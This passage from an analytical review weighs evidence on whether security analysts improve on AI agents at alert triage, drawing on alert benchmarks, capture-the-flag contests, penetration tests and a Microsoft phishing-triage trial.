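Second, the model's verdicts became less accurate when it reviewed its own work. Self-critique corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 right ones, and the checking questions corrected 25 but reversed 132. Both methods reversed about five right verdicts for every wrong one they corrected. In most of the reversals after self-critique, the model had no new evidence and reinterpreted what it already had.

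Third, the agents did no more investigation before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. Four of the five designs found fewer records before closing than before escalating.

The five designs shared a model and a set of tools, yet they often missed different attacks. The best single design escalated only 134 of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 were escalated by at least one design. This matters for the first premise because a second opinion with different mistakes could come from the same model following a different procedure, not only from a person.

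### AIDA, a design that searches harder before closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One AI agent searches for evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision or orders another search. To close an alert, AIDA needs either evidence of a harmless explanation, which an empty search does not provide, or a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

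With the same model and search tools, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so few of those escalations were false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

Most of the improvement in recall seems to have come from better searching, not from the debate between agents. The third agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all correctly, but every one was a false alarm, so it caught no additional attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attacks among 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 attacks, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other agents cut false alarms from five to one.

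The table shows AIDA's results on the full sample alongside some alternatives. Several of the counts follow from the published rates.

| Method | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022 harmless alerts) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest design (best of the five) | 91 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Checking questions (worst of the five) | 158 | 69 | 0.37 |
| Escalate if any of the five designs does | 26 | 143 | 0.70 |
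| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Escalate all alerts from two web-server rules | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |

The benchmark's main limit, shown in the last row, is that two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who noticed this could have outscored AIDA without investigating any alerts. AIDA had no such shortcut built in, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. All but five of the attack alerts came from the early stages of the attack, when the intruder was probing a website, and AIDA missed four of those five.

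AIDA also did well on a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and both recordings come from the same family of datasets. Results depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert sample, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.95 with the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B but only 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B.

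AIDA classified 1,228 of the 1,247 alerts correctly, so if its results held in a real SOC, an analyst who reviewed every verdict could improve accuracy only slightly. An analyst who corrected all 19 errors but also reversed more than about 1.5% of the correct verdicts would make the team less accurate than AIDA alone. Three of the seven missed attacks had log entries that differed from those of harmless events only in details such as the time, so an analyst would need other information to tell them apart.

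The results also depend on what share of alerts are real attacks. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the alerts it escalated would be real attacks. Analysts would still have many false alarms to sort through, and AIDA would still miss 3% of attacks.

### SIR-Bench and its borrowed human baseline

An agent from Amazon Web Services made the opposite kind of mistake, escalating too much. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 794 cases, which they created by replaying variations of 129 patterns from the company's incident records in dedicated cloud accounts. Of these cases, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, wrongly escalating 85.

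The agent's performance varied by type of attack. It detected 99.3% of password-guessing attacks but rejected only 61.0% of the corresponding false alarms. For malicious files, it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms, perhaps because the logs recorded little of what happened inside individual machines. These rates are approximate, since the breakdown by type implies about 100 false alarms, not 85.

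Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By that comparison, the agent appears to be better than people at catching attacks and about equal at dismissing false alarms. But the figures for analysts come from SOC operational data, and no analyst worked through the benchmark's cases. Detection rates from operational data tend to be too high. However, analysts' everyday cases may be harder than simulated ones, which would make the comparison unfair to them.

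Even if these ranges were right, we could not tell from them whether analysts and the agent make mistakes on the same cases. If their mistakes were independent, an assumption that favors the team, an analyst who rechecked the agent's 546 escalations would remove 60 to 68 false alarms but also dismiss 46 to 69 real attacks. At best, rechecking would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were less than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

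Rechecking the cases that the agent closed looks better. The analyst would catch about 12 of the 14 attacks the agent missed and reopen 47 to 70 harmless cases, which is worthwhile if missing an attack is more than about six times as bad as raising a false alarm. But 60% of the benchmark's cases are attacks. If only one case in 1,000 were an attack, the analyst would reopen more than 5,000 harmless cases for each attack she caught. So when attacks are rare, review is not worthwhile just because the analyst and the agent make different mistakes.

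### A student contest with autonomous agents

The most detailed evidence on how people and AI compare on the same problems comes from a capture-the-flag contest. In these contests, players solve security puzzles, such as breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program, to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. They submit the flag to prove they solved the puzzle and earn points.

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour contest at the College of William & Mary with researchers from IBM. The 17 challenges were new, so models could not have seen the solutions in training. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and had access to a chat assistant running Anthropic's Claude models. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest.

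The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the challenges, running each with three Claude models that were also available to the participants. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in computing. Two other combinations would have placed third and fifth. The rest did much worse, and the weakest solved only one challenge, so success depended on both the model and the software around it.

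Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompting was often the bottleneck. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Participants with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The more experienced participants tended to break problems into steps, and the highest scorers also told the assistant what they had already observed and suspected. Some weaker players resubmitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time.

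Prompting probably explains only part of the gap. Some of the agents' advantage may have come from better access to tools, since the best agents could install tools and run commands directly, while many participants copied commands from the chat, ran them and pasted back the results. The link between AI experience and success is also only a correlation. Still, because the agents and the assistant used the same models, the contest shows that a person working with a capable model can achieve less than the model does alone.

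The contest also offers some support for the first premise. On one cryptography challenge, 51% of human teams succeeded, compared with 9 of the 12 agent combinations. On a logic challenge, the figures were 44% and 11 of 12. Agents did worse than people at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They struggled when a task required several tools or a long series of interactions, and often repeated a failing approach until their budget ran out. There were only three reverse-engineering challenges, so the differences between categories are uncertain.

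### What happened when people steered the agent

After the contest, the researchers asked the best agent's developers to return to the five challenges it had failed and guide it where needed. With this help, it solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and put it in first place. Given the contest's scoring, one of the two must have been easy and the other medium.

One of the two involved a program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent had no display in its environment and used up its budget trying to get the program to run. A developer told the agent to study the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the program. These interventions were small, but the developer had to recognise that the agent was stuck.

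On these five challenges, the team outperformed the AI alone, but the test was very favourable to the team. The people steering the agent had built it and knew in advance which challenges it had failed. They never touched its correct answers, so harmful overrides, as defined in the override condition, were zero by design. An analyst reviewing triage verdicts has no such list and has to find the AI's mistakes among its correct verdicts.

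The test also had no comparison group. The agent had already made up to three attempts at each challenge, but it might have solved the same two without a person if it had been given more time, a working display or a different automated procedure. A fairer test would have given the agent the same extra time without a person and used experts who did not know which answers were wrong.

### NeuroGrid and the contests of 2026

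NeuroGrid, a much larger contest organised by the training company Hack The Box, ran for 72 hours in November 2025. The company's report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 AI-agent teams with 958 human teams on 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI-agent teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and the human teams 16%. The best AI-agent team solved 32 challenges, and the best human team solved all 36.

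People oversaw the agents on the "AI" teams and could direct them, so NeuroGrid did not test AI working alone. It compared people using agents with people working without them. This is weak evidence about augmentation, because teams chose their own category and those that could run an agent may have been more skilled to begin with. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe the system that won the AI category, which their company, Alias Robotics, built. It captured 41 of 45 flags, and its design also allowed people to steer it.

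Hack The Box's headline figure is a solve rate for AI-agent teams 3.2 times that of human teams. This figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that very few human teams solved can raise it a lot. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69, although the AI-agent teams were about four times as fast. The company also warns that AI can help junior staff produce more work even when they lack the skill to check that work.

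The best scores slightly favour the first premise. The best human team solved all three challenges that no AI-agent team solved. But there were eight times as many human teams as AI-agent teams, and the best of a large group usually beats the best of a small one even if the groups are equally skilled.

In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark used an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The organisers did not claim that the agents caused the high rankings, and strong teams may be more likely to adopt agents. The contest again did not test AI working alone.

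Codegate, a hacking contest held in Seoul in July 2026, entered an "AI hacker" as a competitor in its own right. It finished 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Twenty teams had qualified for that final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). The winners reportedly owed much of their success to combining several AI models, so this looks like people with AI beating AI alone. But this was a single AI entry, and its low rank may reflect that system's design more than the limits of AI.

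### Penetration tests and newer models

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. It is more realistic than a contest because nobody has planted the flaws or knows how many there are. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws in ten hours and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people.

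Together the professionals reported 49 distinct flaws, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. On a network this large, a second tester of almost any kind is likely to find flaws the first missed. The study did not test whether a professional working with ARTEMIS would find more than the two working separately.

ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. Of its 11 reports, 18% were invalid, and a version using a different model had 45% invalid reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. The agent also had trouble with graphical interfaces, but was better at working through many machines in parallel. These differences support the first premise and suggest a role for people in checking the AI's reports, at least with the models of 2025.

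Newer models have changed the comparison. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisited hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study, in which people using chatbots from August 2025 had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, later used the company's 4.6 models to solve every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of under $20. People did little more than deal with stalled processes. The new models and the switch from chatbot to agent probably both helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

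Since then, AI has completed longer attacks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.

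AI working alone still fails at some hacking tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. People might still help with those challenges, but the tests did not include them. Results from 2025, including those from the student contest and ARTEMIS, also do not show how much a person would add to a model from late 2026.

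### How far a hacking puzzle resembles triage

Success at hacking puzzles suggests that a model understands attacks, which should help it recognise them. But teamwork is much easier on puzzles because players can check their answers. They can try every idea that either a person or the AI comes up with, and a wrong idea only wastes time. If a person could solve 60% of the puzzles, an AI could solve 70%, and their failures were independent, the pair could solve 88% without having to judge in advance whose idea was right.

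Triage has no such check. An analyst can escalate every alert that either she or the AI finds suspicious, but then the team raises the false alarms of both. In ALERT-BENCH, escalating every alert that any of the five designs escalated would have caught 65 more attacks than the best single design and raised 142 more false alarms. The first premise is therefore enough to make a team useful in a contest, but triage also requires the second premise, that analysts can tell which verdicts are wrong. Penetration testing falls in between because testers can usually confirm a reported flaw by trying to exploit it but can't confirm that there are no others.

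Contest puzzles also usually contain everything needed to solve them, whereas many alerts can only be explained with local knowledge, which contests barely measure. Contests may therefore understate what analysts add to a team, while making the members' answers look easier to combine than they are in security operations.

Even realistic attack simulations leave out much of a SOC's work. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models pay no penalty for setting off alerts. An AI that can break into such a network may still be unable to tell an attack from a scheduled scan. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter the attack.

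The contest category closest to an analyst's work is forensics, in which players reconstruct events from evidence such as damaged files or recorded network traffic. Agents did better than human teams at forensics in the student contest. AI-agent teams were also ahead at NeuroGrid, but their lead was smallest in forensics. In both contests, though, players knew from the start that there was something to find.

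## The phishing triage trial

Microsoft has run a randomised trial in which analysts and an AI agent triaged the same items. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks did this. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts sort emails that employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file). Some analysts had help from Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent.

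The agent examines each reported email, including its links and attachments, and writes a verdict with an explanation. According to Microsoft's documentation, it closes the alert if it judges the email harmless and leaves it open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. *Announcing Public Preview*, a Microsoft blog post (cristinadagamah, 2025), states that more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms in most organisations, so analysts don't see most of the queue under this protocol.

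### How the trial worked

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted ten misses and five false alarms to see how analysts handle mistakes. For each miss, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one.

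Each analyst sorted 25 emails. The agent's verdict was right on 23 of them, four malicious and 19 harmless. The other two verdicts were planted errors, one missed attack and one false alarm. The agent caught four of the five attacks, and four of its five malicious verdicts were right, so its recall and precision were both 80%. Bono says this is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples.

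| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | Information about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Aware | 56 | Five flagged emails first | Verdicts, explanations and typical accuracy |
| Blind | 59 | Five flagged emails first | None |

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The group reviewed the whole queue, including the 20 emails the product would have closed. To estimate how the resolve-benign protocol would perform, Bono combined the analysts' verdicts on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

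Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email, because a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. There were five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, so flagging everything and closing everything would each have scored 20 of 40 points. Bono ranked analysts by multiplying their percentiles for speed and accuracy, so an analyst at the 90th percentile for speed and the 40th for accuracy would tie with one at the 60th for both. The top tenth received $85, and those who made an honest effort but finished outside the top 30% received $35.

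### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their own time as the control group did. This figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and closes everything it considers harmless. The gain is smaller if the agent is less accurate or if more of the reported emails are malicious.

| Agent's precision and recall | Malicious share of emails | Gain in attacks found per analyst minute | Part due to closing emails unseen | Part due to verdicts and explanations |
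|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

Bono separated the two parts by applying the resolve-benign protocol to the Blind group, whose members never saw a verdict. Most of the gain remained, and this portion came from the agent deciding on its own which emails people would not read.

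The gain comes mainly from covering more of the queue. The control group took about 57 minutes to sort 25 emails. At that pace, an analyst would get through about a quarter of a 100-email queue in an hour and find four or five of its 20 attacks. An analyst who reads only the 20 emails flagged by an 80% accurate agent would finish in about the same time and find about 14. The agent alone would flag 16 without using any analyst time, so we cannot use attacks found per analyst minute to judge whether the analyst improves on the agent.

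The agent saved little time when the Aware group reviewed the whole queue. They took about 50 minutes and the control group took 57, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.47). They also spent longer than the control group on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. Bono's table gives these per-email times in seconds, but they are consistent with the totals only if they are in minutes. A SOC that requires a person to review every AI verdict, as most AI users in Kohgadai's survey do, is unlikely to get a gain close to 6.5-fold.

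Microsoft's marketing presented this measure of speed as a measure of how many attacks the agent found. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) lists "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's results. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), published the following March, credits the agent with finding 6.5 times more than "human analysts working alone". The control group found 79% of the attacks in the trial's emails, so finding 6.5 times more was impossible.

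### What happened when the agent was wrong

Verdicts were also more accurate under the resolve-benign protocol than in the control group. The F1 score was 0.53 in the control group, 0.93 with a faultless agent, and 0.77 with an agent at 80% precision and recall. The gain with the less accurate agent came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 42% to 88% while recall fell from 79% to 70%.

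Bono adjusted for analysts' experience because the Aware group had the fewest people with less than a year in the job, and these newcomers caught more attacks than more experienced analysts did. He suggests this is because newcomers do more phishing triage in their daily work. After the adjustment, the loss of recall was four points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that productivity rose without reducing protection. But a nonsignificant loss of four points does not show that recall stayed within three points either way, which was the paper's own example of an acceptable change.

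The results for each type of email show how the agent's verdicts affected analysts.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Aware | Control | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst also judged it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst also judged it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Not malicious, correct | Analyst also judged it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
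| Not malicious, wrong | Analyst also judged it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer unaided. The two groups differed little on emails that the agent flagged. Bono reasonably infers that analysts were not simply agreeing whenever the agent labeled an email malicious, although the Aware group still accepted more than half of the planted false alarms.

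When the agent wrongly judged attacks "not malicious", analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for the control group. Among harmless emails that the agent dismissed, these analysts wrongly flagged 14%, compared with 35% for the control group.

Some of this deference was sensible. Under the trial's scoring, flagging an email raised the expected score if the chance that it was malicious exceeded one in five. In the unsorted queue, exactly one email in five was malicious, so any evidence that an email was malicious justified flagging it. Among the emails that the agent had dismissed, only one in 20 was malicious, so the evidence needed to be nearly five times as likely to come from a malicious email as from a harmless one. A rational analyst would therefore have let more attacks through after seeing the agent's verdict.

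Queue order may also have contributed. The Aware group saw dismissed emails only after the five flagged ones, while the control group saw everything in random order. The Aware group could have become less careful because they were tired or felt that the dangerous emails had already gone by. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so comparing it with the others could have separated the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's behaviour table omits the Blind group.

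### What the agent would have scored alone

The trial did not test the agent alone, but its design determines what the agent would have scored. On the original 93 emails, the agent was always right, so its F1 score was 1.0. The team scored 0.93 under the resolve-benign protocol because analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. With the planted mistakes, the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, so its F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the team. In both cases the team showed augmentation, because it outperformed the analysts alone, but not complementarity, because it did not outperform the agent.

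The next table applies the trial's published rates to 100 emails, 20 of them malicious. The figures are calculations, not results that Bono reports. Points follow the trial's scoring, and the maximum is 160.

| Arrangement | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 140 |
| Analyst reviews only flagged emails (resolve-benign) | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 134 |
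| Analyst reviews only dismissed emails | 1.8 | 14.6 | 0.69 | 138 |
| Analyst reviews everything, with verdicts | 3.8 | 12.8 | 0.66 | 132 |
| Analyst without the agent | 3.6 | 28.5 | 0.51 | 117 |

Two of the F1 scores differ slightly from the published 0.77 and 0.53, probably because Bono averaged individual analysts' scores. The agent working alone has the highest F1 score and the most points, though its lead over two of the teams is small.

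Weighting the mistakes differently can change the ranking. The resolve-benign team misses about 2.4 more attacks than unaided analysts but raises about 26 fewer false alarms. If a missed attack is worse than about 11 false alarms, the team does worse than even the analysts alone, assuming the analysts have time to read every email. That threshold is very uncertain because the difference in recall could be due to chance.

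### Which emails are worth reviewing

The override condition requires correct overrides to outnumber harmful ones, and it can be applied separately to the emails the agent flags and those it dismisses. In the same 100 emails, the agent flags 16 attacks and four harmless emails. Analysts who review these wrongly dismiss 12% of the attacks, or 1.9, and remove 46% of the false alarms, or 1.8. Reviewing flagged emails therefore improves on the agent only if a missed attack does slightly less harm than a false alarm, which no SOC would accept.

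The trial's scoring counted a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm. Under that scoring, analysts would have to confirm about 97% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts for this review to break even, but they confirmed only 88%. In practice, analysts also open flagged emails for other reasons, such as finding out who else received the message and approving a response. The trial suggests that they should be reluctant to overturn the agent's verdict when they do.

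The agent dismisses the other 80 emails, including four attacks. Analysts who review these emails catch 54% of the attacks (2.2) and wrongly flag 14% of the 76 harmless emails (10.6), which adds about 4.9 false alarms for each attack caught. Even without counting analysts' time, the review is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring treats a missed attack as four times as bad, so by that measure the review is slightly worse than no review.

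If a missed attack is worse than that, reviewing only the dismissed emails outperforms both the agent and the analyst alone. Reviewing everything can also outperform both, for example if a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but reviewing only the dismissed emails then does far better. Reviewing only the dismissed emails is the reverse of how the product works, and the trial did not test it directly. The Aware group reviewed the dismissed emails after the flagged ones, and analysts who saw only dismissed emails might behave differently.

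Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers would recover more attacks but raise more false alarms. If the reviewers performed like the control group, they would recover 3.3 of the four missed attacks and raise 26.6 false alarms, or about eight for each attack recovered. Compared with reviewers who see the verdict, they would recover about one more attack and raise 16 more false alarms. Hiding the verdict would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were at least about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

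### When attacks are rarer

A queue in which 20% of emails are malicious has an unusually high share of attacks. The share was 12% in Bono's random sample, and some organisations will see much less. The next table shows how much analyst time it would take to review dismissed emails at different base rates. It assumes that the agent's precision and recall stay at 80%, as in Bono's productivity estimates. It also assumes that analysts' error rates stay the same and that they spend 1.8 minutes on each dismissed email, the Aware group's average for harmless ones.

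| Malicious share of emails | Extra false alarms per recovered attack | Analyst hours per recovered attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 12% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 24 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 128 | 27.5 |

If 1% of reported emails are attacks, 10,000 reported emails contain 100 attacks. The agent misses 20 of them, and analysts who review its dismissals recover about 11. But the analysts wrongly flag 14% of the 9,880 harmless emails it dismissed, or about 1,380. A missed attack would have to be about 130 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the review, even if analysts' time were free.

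IRONSCALES's *Why a Falling Cost-Per-Phish Should Worry You* gives an average handling cost of $27.51 per reported phishing email and a labour cost of $71.15 an hour. If each false alarm costs as much to handle as an average reported email, recovering one attack costs roughly $215 when 20% of emails are malicious and $5,500 when 1% are. These figures deserve caution because IRONSCALES sells phishing protection and commissioned the research behind them. A SOC would have to compare the cost of recovering an attack with its expected loss from a missed phishing email, and most missed emails may do no harm.

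Reviewing *flagged* emails, by contrast, may be more worthwhile when attacks are rare. The agent's precision would probably fall below 80%, because it would have more harmless emails to misjudge. If it still flagged 5% of harmless emails, as it did in the trial, only about 14% of its malicious verdicts would be right at a base rate of 1%. Analysts who reviewed those verdicts would remove about 24 false alarms for each attack they wrongly dismissed.

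Under this assumption, the best arrangement at a 1% base rate depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If a missed attack is less than 24 times as bad, analysts should review the flagged emails. If it is more than about 120 times as bad, they should review the dismissed ones. Between those values, the agent is more accurate without either review.

### The case for closing emails unseen

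Bono argues that reviewing the emails the agent considers harmless offers protection that is "minimal because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway". But in the trial, analysts reversed 54% of the agent's wrong dismissals. At that rate, if they accepted every malicious verdict and reviewed the rest, recall would rise from 80% to 91%.

The better argument for closing these emails unseen is that the improvement brings more false alarms and takes analysts' time. At a base rate of 1%, this added burden is so large that Microsoft's practice looks sensible for most phishing. At 20%, leaving aside analysts' time, the practice is right only if a missed attack is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol an "optimal balance" between productivity and protection, but the same paper describes misses as much worse than false alarms and does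 not calculate where the balance lies.

Closing emails without analyst review could also limit what the agent learns. According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can correct a verdict on a reported email and have the agent apply the lesson to similar ones. If analysts review only flagged emails, they can correct the agent's false alarms but will rarely find phishing emails it missed.

### How much weight the results can bear

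Bono works for Microsoft, which was preparing to sell the agent when the paper appeared. The headline figures assume the best case, in which the agent never makes a mistake, even though Microsoft's internal measurements put the agent's accuracy nearer 80%. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 malicious emails in the sample only about 9% of the time, so either these emails were easier than usual or the agent was better than Microsoft's figures suggest. However, the paper reports the rates needed for the recalculation, including the one least favourable to the product.

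Every rate in the recalculation has sampling error. Each analyst judged only one planted miss, so the 46% is based on about 56 decisions and could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 59%. That range alone would put the break-even ratio at a 20% base rate between 4.0 and 6.5. If analysts wrongly flagged 8% of harmless emails instead of 14%, the ratio would be 2.8, and if they wrongly flagged 20%, it would be 7.0. The difference between the agent's F1 score of 0.80 and the team's 0.77 is too small to show that reviewing flagged emails makes the result worse. There is stronger evidence that analysts missed more attacks when the agent had dismissed them.

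These calculations also leave out the uncertainty from having so few emails. All the malicious ones came from a pool of 11, so the rates may depend on how convincing those messages were, no matter how many analysts took part.

The trial is also limited because the agent's mistakes were planted. The agent had judged these emails correctly, and Bono assigned the wrong verdicts himself, so the planted misses were no harder for people than other attacks. The control group missed 17% of them and 18% of the attacks that the agent caught. Genuine misses may be disguised well enough to fool analysts too, in which case review would recover fewer attacks than the trial implies. The trial therefore tests whether analysts can tell which verdicts are wrong, but not whether they and the agent naturally make different mistakes. The borrowed explanations may also have made the planted mistakes easier to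 spot, if they were less persuasive than what the agent would have written for its own mistakes, or harder to spot, if they lacked a telltale flaw.

The trial probably understates what analysts can do. Its participants came from outside Microsoft, so they had little of the local knowledge that often settles whether a message is legitimate. They chose a pace of about two minutes per email, and their pay rewarded speed. According to an earlier Microsoft product page, manual triage may take up to 30 minutes per alert, and Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026) cites an average of 27.5 minutes for dealing with a phishing email in 2022. Those figures may include work beyond the verdict, but analysts with more time and context might well have made fewer harmful overrides.

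Analysts in the trial also knew roughly how accurate the agent was. Few SOCs can tell their staff this with confidence, because nobody checks most closed alerts. Without that information, analysts might trust the agent too much or too little. The trial covered a single session with a new tool, so we can't tell from it how analysts' trust would change after months of mostly correct verdicts.

Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems. The documentation for the extended agent mentions its performance in controlled evaluations, but Bono's trial covered only reported emails. Whether an account alert is a real attack may depend on facts that no email contains, such as whether an employee was travelling, so the agent's accuracy and the break-even ratios may not carry over to these alerts.

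## Other trials and field studies of AI-assisted analysts

Researchers and vendors have also compared analysts with and without AI on security work other than phishing triage. Most report that analysts do better with AI, but almost none scored the AI alone.

Some of these studies were experiments. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested an early version of Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an AI agent from the vendor Dropzone AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues gave chatbots to people who were not security analysts.

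Other studies took their data from working SOCs. Microsoft researchers analysed records from live operations in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) and *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025). *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) reports timings of an early version of an AI assistant, or "companion", at a university SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes what happened when analysts used a later version in their daily work.

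| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Main result | Run or funded by | AI-alone arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 security professionals, two simulated attacks | Random assignment to Copilot or no Copilot | 7% higher score, 23% less time | Microsoft | No |
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 people without security expertise, same tasks | Random assignment to Copilot or no Copilot | 35% higher score, 26% less time | Microsoft | No |
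| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 SOC and incident-response staff, two escalated alerts | Random assignment to Dropzone's agent or manual work | 45% and 61% faster, 22% and 29% more accurate | Cloud Security Alliance, with support from Dropzone AI | No |
| Tariq and colleagues | 58 non-experts, emails or network traffic | Each person with and without a chatbot | F1 score up from 0.81 to 0.84 (emails) and from 0.65 to 0.77 (traffic) | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | Yes |
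| Bono and colleagues, 2024 | 95,522 real incidents | 89 adopters of AI and 88 matched non-adopters | 30% shorter resolution time in the third month | Microsoft | No |
| Bono and colleagues, 2025 | Real incidents, data-loss alerts and device problems | Adoption of AI against four performance measures | Improvement on all four | Microsoft | No |
| Banstola and colleagues | Two researchers, eight real tickets | Each ticket once by hand and once with AI | 36% less time in total | University of South Florida researchers | No |
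| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | Six analysts, 108 real tickets | Measured time with AI against analysts' estimates without it | 30% to 50% less time | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research | No |

### The Copilot and Dropzone trials

The Copilot trials date from late 2023 and early 2024, so they are mainly of historical interest. Edelman and colleagues gave participants access to a Microsoft security product containing records of two simulated attacks, a ransomware intrusion and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote an incident summary.

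Copilot raised novices' average score from 7.15 to 9.67 out of 15, while professionals' average rose only from 9.07 to 9.74. Novices with Copilot therefore scored higher than professionals without it. Professionals clearly improved at analysing scripts, but their scores on the other two sets of questions barely changed. They also spent 26% longer on the response questions, probably because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

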